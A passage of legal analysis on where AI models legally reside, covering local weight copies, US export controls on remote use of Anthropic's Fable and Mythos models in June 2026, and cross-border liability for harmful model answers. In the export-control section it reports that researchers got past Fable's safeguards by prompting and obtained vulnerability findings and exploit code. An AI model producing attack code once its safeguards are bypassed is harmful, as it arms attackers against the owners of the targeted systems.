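| Keep a copy in Brazil | Add a copy in São Paulo | Yes |
| Keep the only copy in Brazil | Delete all the others | No, since two countries can't both have the only copy |
| Send copies out of Brazil only on conditions | Seek approval before copying the weights from São Paulo | Yes, for copies leaving Germany |
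| Run the model only in Brazil | Stop running it everywhere else | Only if each duty covers just that country's customers |

The Indian approach is therefore nearly useless for weights, unless a country wants to keep a model developed there to itself. The Chinese approach has the same weakness as a court order against moving a single copy, because the company can duplicate the weights in Virginia without involving Brazil.

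A duty to keep a copy is workable and cheap. A one-terabyte drive costs perhaps a hundred dollars. Running the model locally is far more expensive, because the weights have to fit in the chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes:

10¹² bytes ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip) = 12.5

The company would need at least 13 chips, and in practice 16 (two standard servers) to leave room for the calculations. At about $25,000 each, the chips alone would cost $400,000 per country, even if hardly anyone there used the model.

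Local copies also create a greater security risk for weights than for personal data. A thief who breaks into a Brazilian database of Brazilian customers gets only those customers' records, but a thief who breaks into any site with a working copy of the model gets all the weights. If each site independently had a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft each year, the annual chance of losing the weights would be about 3 per cent with three sites and 26 per cent with thirty (1 − 0.99³⁰). A safety regulator who demanded a local copy could therefore make the model more dangerous, particularly if other countries did the same.

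In return, the regulator could inspect the copy, much as India's central bank wanted to inspect payment records. But the company might deposit one version of the model in Brazil and serve Brazilian customers a different one from Singapore. Officials could send both versions the same questions and compare the answers, which would catch a careless company more often than a dishonest one. The officials couldn't stop anyone from using the copies in other countries.

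A local copy can help a country keep access to a model. If the United States ordered the company to cut off Brazil, a Brazilian operator with its own copy could keep running the model, provided that it also had the decryption key, the software, enough chips and a legal right to use the model. The copy would still become outdated if the company stopped sending updates.

### Local copies in government contracts

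No country appears to have a general law requiring foreign developers to keep weights on its territory, but many countries are trying to build AI capabilities free of foreign control. Kurosaki cites a count of nearly 130 such national initiatives in more than 50 countries as of January 2026. Governments that have secured local copies of weights have mostly done so through contracts, often to protect their own data.

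In the clearest case, France's armed forces ministry announced in January 2026 that it had signed a framework agreement with the French developer Mistral and that the models would run on French infrastructure. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced a plan to offer OpenAI's models to German public bodies through Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary with German data centres. Neither arrangement stops the developer from keeping copies elsewhere. The German one also relies on Microsoft's technology, so local hosting removes only part of the dependence on American companies.

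The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 scores bidders for cloud contracts partly on how far their AI models are developed, trained, hosted and governed under EU control. Both the location of the weights and who controls them count towards the score. Considering both is sensible in light of the Microsoft case, because a model stored in Frankfurt but controlled from Seattle is only partly European.

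In April 2025, Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend its European services. The promise concerned cloud software, but the same arrangement would suit weights because it covers the right to run the copy as well as its location.

A government can host published weights in its own country without a promise from the developer. In January 2025 India's technology minister said that the country would host the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, to address worries about users' data going to China. DeepSeek can't withdraw those copies, but hosting them gives India no say over how DeepSeek trains its next model.

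Google goes further than most developers of unpublished models: since August 2025 it has offered Gemini on "air-gapped" machines, which sit in the customer's own data centre with no connection to Google or the internet. Singapore's government technology agency is one of the customers. Google can't switch off such a copy remotely, so an American order to stop serving Singapore would not disable it immediately. But Google also couldn't switch it off if it discovered that the model was dangerous, and would have to persuade the customer to install a fix.

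## The place of inference, and whether remote access is an export

Most customers of an unpublished model send prompts to a machine somewhere else. Only a few, such as Google's air-gapped customers, receive a copy of the model. Suppose a user in Canada sends a prompt to the Delaware company's copy in Virginia. The weights stay in Virginia, and only the prompt and the answer cross the border. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes up about 4 kilobytes, and the one-terabyte model is 250 million times as large.

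Inference in Virginia gives the United States an ordinary territorial claim over what the company does there, and Congress could forbid the company to run the model for anybody. Export law is narrower. It applies when a controlled item leaves the country or a foreign person receives certain knowledge, so it covers the Canadian's question only if the exchange transferred such an item or such knowledge. For years the American government held that remote use transfers neither, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department departed from that position for two AI models.

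### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they shared one underlying model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Fable went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable's safeguards through prompting. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

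On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to obtain an individual licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. This included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. American law treats such a release as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency.

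Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the order as suspending all access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including those on the company's own staff. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

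On 26 June a second letter removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the list, which covers organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Department kept the right to reimpose a licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, which included reporting malicious activity and working with the government on future releases.

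### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transfer that the June order covered: sending the model out of the United States, sending it from one foreign country to another, transferring it within a foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. All four can apply to a file of weights, but they apply to the Canadian's question only if using a model counts as receiving it.

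The Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations define a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, or a spoken or written exchange of either. A foreign engineer who works directly with the weights at Anthropic probably receives a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer doesn't, because the customer never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The essay adds that the Bureau said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, since it doesn't reveal the technology. If customers received no release, the Commerce Department had no authority under the deemed-export rule to keep foreign customers inside the United States from using Fable.

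The definition of a deemed export also covers source code, the form of a program that a programmer writes, but not object code, the form that a computer executes. An American firm can therefore give a foreign employee in Boston a controlled program in executable form without making a deemed export. Weights resemble object code in that machines use them and people can't read them. If they count as object code, even giving a foreign engineer in Virginia the whole file would not be a deemed export. The abandoned 2025 control on weights avoided this difficulty by listing them under E, the American control list's letter for technology, instead of D for software. In 2026 the Department had no such listing to rely on. The exclusion wouldn't help a company that sent the file to Canada, because sending object code out of the country is still an export.

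The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic might have used the exemption for published software, because Fable was so widely available. This argument looks weaker because, although Anthropic had sold the public access to Fable, nobody outside the company could copy the model or pass it on. To rely on the exemption, Anthropic would have had to argue that its customers had in some sense received the model, which would have contradicted its better argument that they hadn't received it.

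### Answers as technology

The government could try to treat the answer as the export, since the Canadian certainly receives it. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes between controls on the weights, on dangerous outputs and on all access to the running model. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using certain items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some outputs. If Fable wrote working attack code for somebody in Canada, the code might qualify as technology, and it would clearly have been released to that person.

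Most answers contain no controlled technology, however. Drafting a lease for a Canadian landlord exports none on any reading of the rules. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Department also restricted the models themselves without naming the controlled items that their answers would help someone build or use. The controls are limited even for attack code. Since 2022, American rules on hacking tools have let companies send most such technology to most countries without a licence, and they exempt information shared to disclose and fix vulnerabilities.

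The theory therefore supports a duty to block certain answers. It could support a ban on all foreign use only if blocking failed so often that nothing short of a ban would work. Rozenshtein makes the same point about the June order, which would have to be justified as a preventive measure on the ground that Fable's safeguards were weak. The two sides disagreed about whether they were.

A model can also be transferred through its answers by **distillation**, which means training a new model on them. A million answers of 4 kilobytes each come to 4 gigabytes, or 0.4 per cent of the size of the one-terabyte weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from those answers, but a rival might use them to train a model that reproduces some of the original's abilities. Anthropic can hardly dismiss this risk, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this to its models.

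The Harvard essay replies that the regulations exclude object code even though engineers can also work backwards from it to source code, with difficulty. This comparison is only partly convincing, because the exclusion is limited to deemed exports and a rival that distils an American model may well be abroad. Distillation also differs in that it produces a new model, which the rival can run without Anthropic.

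A better objection is that somebody who runs thousands of accounts and collects millions of answers may obtain something close to the model through distillation, though the landlord with one lease obtains nothing like it. That risk gives the government a reason to require limits on volume and checks on suspicious accounts. But if the mere possibility of distillation made every answer a transfer of the model, every chatbot provider in the United States would be exporting its model continually.

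### Remote use as a service

Until June 2026, American companies had good reason to think that remote use was a service outside export control. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions from the Bureau, dated 2009, 2011 and 2014, which the industry has widely relied on and which were still on the Bureau's website after the order. In 2009 the Bureau treated renting out computing power as a service that the regulations do not cover, though any controlled software the provider sent to the customer would still be an export. The 2011 opinion concerned foreign engineers who maintain a cloud provider's systems, and the 2014 opinion concerned software that customers use online. According to Mayer Brown, the Bureau has consistently held that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export unless technology or source code is transferred.

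An advisory opinion answers one company's question about its own facts, and the Bureau may change its interpretation. But the Bureau had put its view in writing three times, and the rest of the government apparently agreed that the law had a gap. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate remote access as well as exports. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reproduces the debate, in which the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, called the lack of this power a "major loophole" and Representative Gabe Amo said that existing law did not explicitly cover access over a network.

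The bill was still pending on 30 June, according to Mayer Brown, which treats it as a sign that the Bureau needs new authority. The bill is reasonable evidence of what members of the House believed, but courts give little weight to bills that only one chamber has passed. Legislators also sometimes write a power into law to remove doubt about whether an agency already has it. For chips, the Bureau worked around the gap in November 2026 by requiring a licence to supply the hardware when certain foreign companies would use it remotely.

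Lawler and the other supporters talked mainly about Chinese companies renting advanced chips, but the bill's text would also cover AI models. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access to an item over a network "from a location other than where the item is physically located", if the Commerce Secretary finds that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Weights in Virginia could be such an item. The definition doesn't require the connection to cross a border, so a Canadian student's use of a model in Virginia from Boston would also meet it. One cosponsor told the House that the bill covered people from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China, but the definition isn't limited to them.

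The government can still restrict something that counts as a service. American sanctions on Russia already restrict certain cloud services. The Treasury administers these sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a different statute with a broader concept of a transaction. But that statute bars the government from controlling "informational materials", and a court might decide that a model's answers qualify. The Harvard essay concludes that neither set of powers clearly supports what the Department did.

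### The government's case

The Department cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by telling a company that it needs a licence. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations lets the Bureau send such a notice when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that companies call these notices "is informed" letters and that the Department has used them fairly regularly to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers. The June order was unusual in its breadth.

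The government has a respectable argument from these texts. Congress gave the Department a fast procedure for new technologies because writing a rule can take longer than releasing a model. Under the Act, an export "includes" shipments, transmissions and releases to foreign persons, and "includes" leaves room for other kinds of transfer. Mayer Brown criticizes the order but accepts that the models' reported ability to attack computer systems is a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. The order's worldwide scope is harder to defend because it covers Canada, which is not one of the listed countries. The Department could answer that Anthropic had no way to tell a Canadian user from a Chinese intelligence officer posing as one.

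Even under section 4817(b)(1), the government has to identify a transfer, because the section authorises controls on exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of technology. The procedure is also disputed. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether the Department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

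Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, gave a partial answer to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler said there had been no interagency review and that a letter of this kind didn't require one. Kessler denied that the order was based on a phone call, reportedly from Amazon's chief executive, and said that officials had evaluated the risks of the model's "dissemination". Kessler indicated that the technical assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. But by speaking of "dissemination", Kessler assumed the point in dispute, because Anthropic had let people use Fable without giving them the model.

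According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had shown the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If so, removing Fable kept very little from attackers. The government still had some reason for concern, because Fable had the same underlying model as Mythos, and a more thorough bypass might have exposed much greater abilities. Nobody had found one, and Anthropic reports that the Center's researchers later called its safeguards extraordinarily strong.

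No court has decided which side was right about the law. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington, DC. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it had built into its platform, and argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act. It would have faced a serious obstacle, since the Act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of government agencies. Legion would have had to show that the Department had clearly exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. It dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. (Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order is not disinterested.)

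### Nationality inside the border

As Anthropic understood the order, an American in Boston could use Fable on a server in Virginia but a Canadian at the next desk could not, even though the user, the model and the answer would all stay in the United States. The test differs slightly from nationality, because the American definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents and includes companies incorporated abroad. A Canadian with a green card could therefore have used the model.

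The United States gave its order to an American company, so it didn't need jurisdiction over Canadians. The users' nationality only determined which customers the company had to refuse. International law gives Canada little basis for objecting to the United States making such a rule, even though Canadians lose a service. Other governments can still complain about how the United States uses this power, and HEAL Security reports that the European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

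The deemed-export rule makes most sense for engineers. A foreign engineer who learns in Texas how to make a controlled chip can go home with the method, and the American government can't take it back. A customer of a hosted model gets only its answers, while the model stays on the company's server and the company can close the account. Anthropic's own foreign researchers are more like the engineer, because they may learn how the company trains its models, but Rozenshtein thought Anthropic might need those same researchers to fix the safeguards.

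Suppose the United States required a licence for foreign use of the Delaware company's model. The result would depend on what made the use foreign:

| User and server | Server outside the US | User outside the US | User is a foreign person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian firm in São Paulo, served from Singapore | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| The same firm, served from Virginia | No licence | Licence | Licence |
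| Brazilian engineer visiting Texas, served from Virginia | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| American engineer visiting São Paulo, served from Virginia | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| American engineer in Texas, served from Singapore | Licence | No licence | No licence |

The order as written was broader than any one of these tests because it covered both "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person. If using a model counts as exporting it, Anthropic would also have needed a licence to serve the American in São Paulo.

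A test based on the server's location is the easiest to apply, since the company knows where its copies are. It is also easy to avoid, more so than the other tests, because the company could move the Brazilian firm's traffic from Singapore to Virginia, and the firm would get the same answers without a licence. The server's location matters more for the weights, which somebody could steal or seize in Singapore, than for controlling who uses the model.

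The user's location is harder to establish. A company can estimate it from an internet address and payment details, and American developers already refuse customers in some countries this way. But a user can defeat the estimate by routing traffic through another country. Where the location is known, this test follows the border and treats everyone inside the country alike. It does little to stop an attacker abroad who can work through a rented machine in Texas.

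Nationality is harder to change than location, but a provider cannot tell a user's nationality from an internet connection. A business customer may also have one account for employees of several nationalities. After the June order, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Checking passports would burden millions of people who are no threat, and it would be a poor way to find those who are. The Department itself relaxed the test on 26 June, when it allowed foreign employees of listed organisations to use Mythos and relied on their employers to be careful. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality on 12 June, Americans could have kept using Fable, including any who wanted to carry out cyberattacks.

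## The place of the output and the harm: which court and which law

Export controls apply before anyone is hurt. Once a model has injured someone, the location of its weights hardly matters to that person's claim for compensation. Courts mostly consider where the damage occurred and whether they have jurisdiction over whoever caused it.

Suppose the Brazilian firm asks the Delaware company's model how long to air out a warehouse after fumigating it against insects. The model's answer is two hours, but the safe time is two days. The firm copies the figure into its report. The German business, which is in Hamburg, buys the report, and one of its employees enters a warehouse too early and suffers lasting lung damage.

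The employee's case has three steps, each with its own rules. The employee has to find a court that will hear the case, the court has to decide which country's law applies, and, if the employee wins, the judgment has to be enforced, perhaps in another country.

### Courts in the EU

The European Union's main rules on which courts can hear a case are in *Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012*, which lawyers call Brussels Ia. A claimant can sue a defendant domiciled in the EU in that defendant's home state. In tort cases (claims for wrongs other than breach of contract), Article 7(2) also lets the claimant sue in the courts "for the place where the harmful event occurred or may occur".

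A harmful event can occur in two places for the purposes of jurisdiction. *Jurisdiction in tort claims for non-physical harm under Brussels 2012, Article 7(2)* traces this reading to *Bier*, a case about a French mine whose salt, dumped in the Rhine, damaged a Dutch nursery. The EU's Court of Justice held that the claimant could sue either where the causal event took place or where the damage did. If a company in Paris had made the model, the employee could sue it in Paris or in Hamburg. The place of training might add another option. In *Kainz* (2014), a case about a bicycle, the Court held that the causal event in a product case takes place where the manufacturer made the product. It is unclear how this would apply to a model trained in two countries.

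Financial losses are harder to locate. If the bad advice had cost the business only money, a court would have to decide where the money was lost. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2025) concludes that the location of an investment account isn't enough by itself to settle this, and that the EU Court of Justice has not yet developed a consistent approach.

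Article 7(2) covers only defendants domiciled in the EU, so it doesn't apply to the Delaware company or the Brazilian firm. Each member state applies its own rules to defendants from outside the EU, with a few exceptions, such as consumers' claims against companies that direct their business at the consumer's country. Germany's rules lead to the same result here, because its courts can hear a tort claim where the injury happened. German law also lets a claimant sue a foreign defendant in Germany if it has property there, although the courts require some further connection to the country.

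The Commission objects that these national rules vary greatly and that some are "exorbitant". Claimants also can't use the EU rule on connected claims to add a non-EU defendant to a case against an EU company. The Commission proposed common rules for such defendants in 2010, but they were largely dropped. The European Commission's *Review of EU rules on jurisdiction* (2026) again lists such rules as an option, with a proposal planned for late 2027. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU call on cross-border civil judgments* (2026), the consultation on the review ran until 24 November. Most member states had told the Commission that they saw no problem, so the option may well fail again.

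### The applicable law

A court in Hamburg must use the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), known as Rome II, to decide which country's law applies. The regulation can require the court to apply another country's law instead of German law, even if that country is outside the EU.

The general rule, in Article 4, is that the law of the country where the damage occurs applies, regardless of where the event that caused it happened or where its indirect consequences follow. The employee's lungs were damaged in Germany, so German law applies, even if the model ran in Singapore and the employee later lost a job in Austria. Exceptions apply if both sides live in the same country or the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country.

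Article 5 has a separate sequence for damage caused by a product. The court applies the first of these laws that fits:

1. the law of the country where the injured person lived, if the product was marketed there;
2. the law of the country where someone acquired the product, if it was marketed there;
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if it was marketed there.

However, if the defendant could not reasonably foresee that the product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in that country, the court applies the law of the defendant's habitual residence, which for a company is its place of central administration. If the Delaware company's managers work in San Francisco, California law would apply.

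The place of inference could matter in two ways. First, when damage arises from the operation of a branch or other establishment, the regulation treats the establishment's location as the company's residence. A staffed office in Singapore might qualify, but a room of rented servers probably wouldn't. Second, under Article 17, the court takes into account the safety rules in force where the event that caused the harm happened. If Singapore had a standard for testing models before they give safety advice, the Hamburg court could use it as evidence of how careful the company had been.

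Rome II doesn't cover defamation or violations of privacy, so if the report had falsely accused someone of fraud, each country's courts would use their own national rules to decide which law applies.

### Software as a product

Under ordinary German tort law, the employee would have to prove that the Delaware company was at fault. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, the new Product Liability Directive, removes that requirement for defective products, including software. According to a recital, this applies whether the software is stored on a device or used through the cloud, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A developer therefore can't avoid the directive by keeping its weights on foreign servers, which is how it can avoid the British import rule that Getty relied on.

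The directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), issued in May, changed the date from 9 December. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether it covers software. Developers replace their models so often that the cut-off will soon matter little.

Directives generally don't bind private companies until a member state turns them into national law. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new rules cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria is late. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian draft was out for consultation until 12 November, and that the government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. An Austrian injured by a new model might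 have to rely on the older law for a while.

If the manufacturer is outside the Union, the directive also makes its importer and authorised representative liable. If there is neither, any "fulfilment service provider", a firm that provides services such as storing and dispatching goods, is liable. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the Union, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

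These rules suit physical goods better than hosted models. Nobody warehouses or dispatches a hosted model, and if the Delaware company sells access directly to German customers, there may be no separate importer either. A representative appointed under the EU AI Act would probably fit the definition. If the company has not appointed one, there may be nobody in the Union to sue.

The directive also helps claimants get evidence, which is useful when the defendant's records are in Virginia. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order disclosure. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, without needing help from an American court. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

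Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, or loss of data that isn't used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The employee can claim under it, but the Hamburg business can't use it to recover the cost of a closed warehouse.

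The employee would still face a serious objection, because the recitals also exclude information from the meaning of "product". In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The Delaware company could compare its model's answer to that column. The employee could reply that a newspaper only prints its author's advice, while the model is software that produced the advice by running. The employee's argument seems better, since otherwise the directive would cover very little of what language models do, but the Court has not settled the point.

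### American courts

In the United States, a claimant can bring any claim against a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its principal place of business. In other states, the claim must "arise out of or relate to" the company's contacts with the state.

The Supreme Court explained the second half of that phrase in *Ford v. Montana* (2021). A Ford Explorer had crashed in Montana and killed its driver, and a passenger in another Ford had been badly injured in Minnesota. Ford had designed the cars in Michigan, built them in Kentucky and Canada, and first sold them in other states. It argued that its business in Montana and Minnesota had not caused the accidents. The Court ruled against Ford without dissent, because the company had advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states for years.

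This reasoning suits AI models quite well. If the injured employee had worked in Montana and the Delaware company sold the same model there, it shouldn't matter that this particular answer went from Singapore to a customer in Brazil. But the Court said in a footnote that it was not considering internet transactions, which might raise questions of their own.

Lower courts have had to answer some of those questions. In *Briskin v. Shopify*, a Californian bought clothes from an online shop that used Shopify, a Canadian company, to handle the payment. Shopify allegedly put tracking software on the buyer's phone and collected personal data. It argued that it treated customers everywhere alike and had not singled out California. In April 2025 an eleven-judge panel of a federal appeals court held that a company can deliberately aim its conduct at California without preferring it to other places.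 A developer that serves users in every American state would struggle to make Shopify's argument there. However, Shopify allegedly knew that the buyer's phone was in California, whereas the Delaware company knew only that it was answering a firm in Brazil.

Few courts have ruled on whether they have jurisdiction over AI developers themselves. In 2024 a federal court in Tennessee held that it lacked jurisdiction over Anthropic, a Californian company that music publishers had sued for copying lyrics, and sent the case to California. Getty first sued Stability AI in Delaware, where the English company disputed the court's jurisdiction. Getty dropped that case in August 2025, after two and a half years, and refiled in California.

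The closest case on injury from a model's output is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a mother brought in Florida after her teenage son, who had had long conversations with a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims against the Californian company proceed, including claims that treated its app as a defective product, and let the mother gather evidence on whether the court had power over the company's two founders. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

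Congress may be able to extend the federal courts' reach over foreign AI developers, though it has passed no statute that does so. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution limits the federal government's power to bring foreign defendants into court less strictly than it limits the states' power. The Court upheld a statute that lets American victims of terrorism sue two Palestinian organisations over attacks abroad.

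### The hosted model

The employee in Hamburg has several possible defendants:

| Defendant | Courts | Law in a German court |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware company | Hamburg, under German rules; Delaware | German, or California's if the product rule applies and it couldn't foresee sales in Germany |
| Brazilian firm | Hamburg, under German rules; Brazil | German |
| The Delaware company's representative in Dublin, if it has one | Ireland; Hamburg, under Article 7(2) | German |
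| The employer | Hamburg | German, but accident insurance replaces most claims |

The Brazilian firm is the easiest to blame, because it sold safety advice without checking it. Its report is information rather than a product, so the employee would have to prove fault. German law largely replaces employees' claims against their employers with compulsory accident insurance. The insurer can then take over the employee's claims against others, and it can probably better afford to sue an American company.

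The employee's best claim against the Delaware company would be under the new directive, but the model reached Germany only through a report. The company could argue that it supplied the model to a customer in Brazil and placed nothing on the Union market. If it also sells the same model to German customers, the employee could answer that the product is on that market. With a car, the court would ask whether the individual vehicle had been placed on the market. Every customer of a hosted model uses the same weights, so it makes more sense to ask whether the model has been, although the directive doesn't say so.

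If this argument fails, the employee can still sue for negligence. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposal that would have made fault easier to prove against AI companies. The EU AI Act covers some systems whose output is used in the Union, but it gives injured people no general right to damages.

The employee could also sue in Delaware, but American courts give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court and may dismiss a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. A Delaware court might do so here because the injury, the warehouse and the doctors are all in Germany.

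### The altered model

In the open-weight version, the Delaware company publishes the weights. A stranger fine-tunes them, perhaps carelessly or maliciously, and uploads the result under a pseudonym. The Brazilian firm downloads this copy and runs it in São Paulo. The altered model gives the two-hour figure, which the original would not have given.

| Defendant | Courts | Law in a German court |
|---|---|---|
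| The stranger | Hamburg in principle, if anyone can find them | German, or the stranger's home law if the product rule applies and sales in Germany were unforeseeable |
| Delaware company | Hamburg, under German rules; Delaware | As in the hosted version |
| Brazilian firm | Hamburg, under German rules; Brazil | German |

Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then makes it available on the market counts as its manufacturer. The stranger may not have made the model available in this sense, because that requires commercial activity, and a free upload under a pseudonym may not qualify. The modification may not be substantial either. Where no safety rule sets another threshold, a modification is substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee it. If the developer predicted this kind of tampering,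 it might therefore be harder to treat the stranger as the manufacturer. Even if the stranger does count as the manufacturer, anyone suing in a German court must name the defendant and provide an address.

The Delaware company would probably first invoke the exception for free and open-source software, which covers software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity". A university that publishes a model for research should qualify, but a company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid service probably doesn't, because free supply counts as commercial under the directive if it is part of a business. The recitals also describe open-source software as having openly shared source code and being free for anyone to use, modify and pass on. Weights published without the training code may not fit that description, nor may weights released under a licence with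 commercial conditions, like Kimi K3's.

The company has a stronger defence on the facts. A manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, unless the defect comes from something still within its control, such as a software update. A company controls a model it hosts, but once it has published the weights, it can release a better version and can't make anyone install it. The employee could try to show that the original was already defective because its safeguards were too easy to remove. If the employee succeeded, the stranger's part in the harm would not reduce the company's liability.

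The employee would do best to sue the Brazilian firm, which can be identified and located and which chose to rely on an anonymous download. If the Hamburg business had instead bought a warehouse safety app containing the altered model, the app's maker would be liable for the whole product, including any open-source parts. If the maker were based in Germany, the employee could sue it there.

### Terms of service

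The Delaware company's terms of service probably require customers to sue in its home state under that state's law. The Brazilian firm accepted those terms when it opened an account, so they would normally govern a dispute between the two companies, but the employee in Hamburg never agreed to them.

European law largely protects people in that position. Rome II lets businesses choose the law for a future tort if they negotiate the agreement freely, but their choice "shall not prejudice the rights of third parties". Under the new directive, no contract can limit or exclude liability to the injured person. Even customers are partly protected if they are consumers. A German who subscribes to the model at home can generally sue in Germany if the company directs its business there, whatever the terms say. American courts also usually refuse to bind people to a contract they didn't sign, but they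 make exceptions for someone who relies on the contract to bring the claim.

The terms can still determine who pays in the end. If the Delaware company has to pay the employee, a clause in its contract may let it recover the money from the Brazilian firm in the court that the contract names. If the Brazilian firm downloaded a stranger's copy, there may be no such clause.

### Collecting the money

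If the Hamburg court awards the employee €500,000, the judgment is enforceable throughout the EU. The employee could collect the money without seizing the weights if the Delaware company has enough other assets there, such as Irish servers it owns or payments its European customers owe it.

Outside the EU, the employee has to ask local courts to recognize the judgment. Most American states, including Delaware, have adopted a uniform law under which their courts generally enforce foreign money judgments if the foreign court was impartial and had jurisdiction by American standards. A company that sells its model in Germany would find it hard to deny that German courts had jurisdiction, though one that had merely answered a Brazilian customer would have a better chance of contesting jurisdiction in Brazil. A 2010 federal statute makes foreign defamation judgments harder to enforce if the foreign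 country protects speech less than American law does. In Brazil, the Superior Court of Justice has to approve foreign judgments before they can be enforced.

A German judgment would be harder to enforce in Singapore. Under the common law that Singapore inherited from England, its courts recognize a foreign court's jurisdiction over a defendant only if the defendant was present in the foreign country or agreed to be sued there, so an injury in Hamburg isn't enough. The company could stay away from the German trial and leave its assets in Singapore, although it would then give up the chance to defend itself in Hamburg.

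The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 makes it easier to enforce a judgment from one member country in another. Its members include the EU and the United Kingdom. The United States signed it in 2022 but did not ratify it at that point. Even if it had, the convention's rule for physical injuries might not help the employee, because it covers judgments from the country where the act that directly caused the harm took place. The Delaware company's act was arguably running the model in Singapore. The place of inference hardly mattered to the court in Hamburg, but unless another ground applied, such as a German branch, it could determine whether the employee gets paid.

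### Liability everywhere

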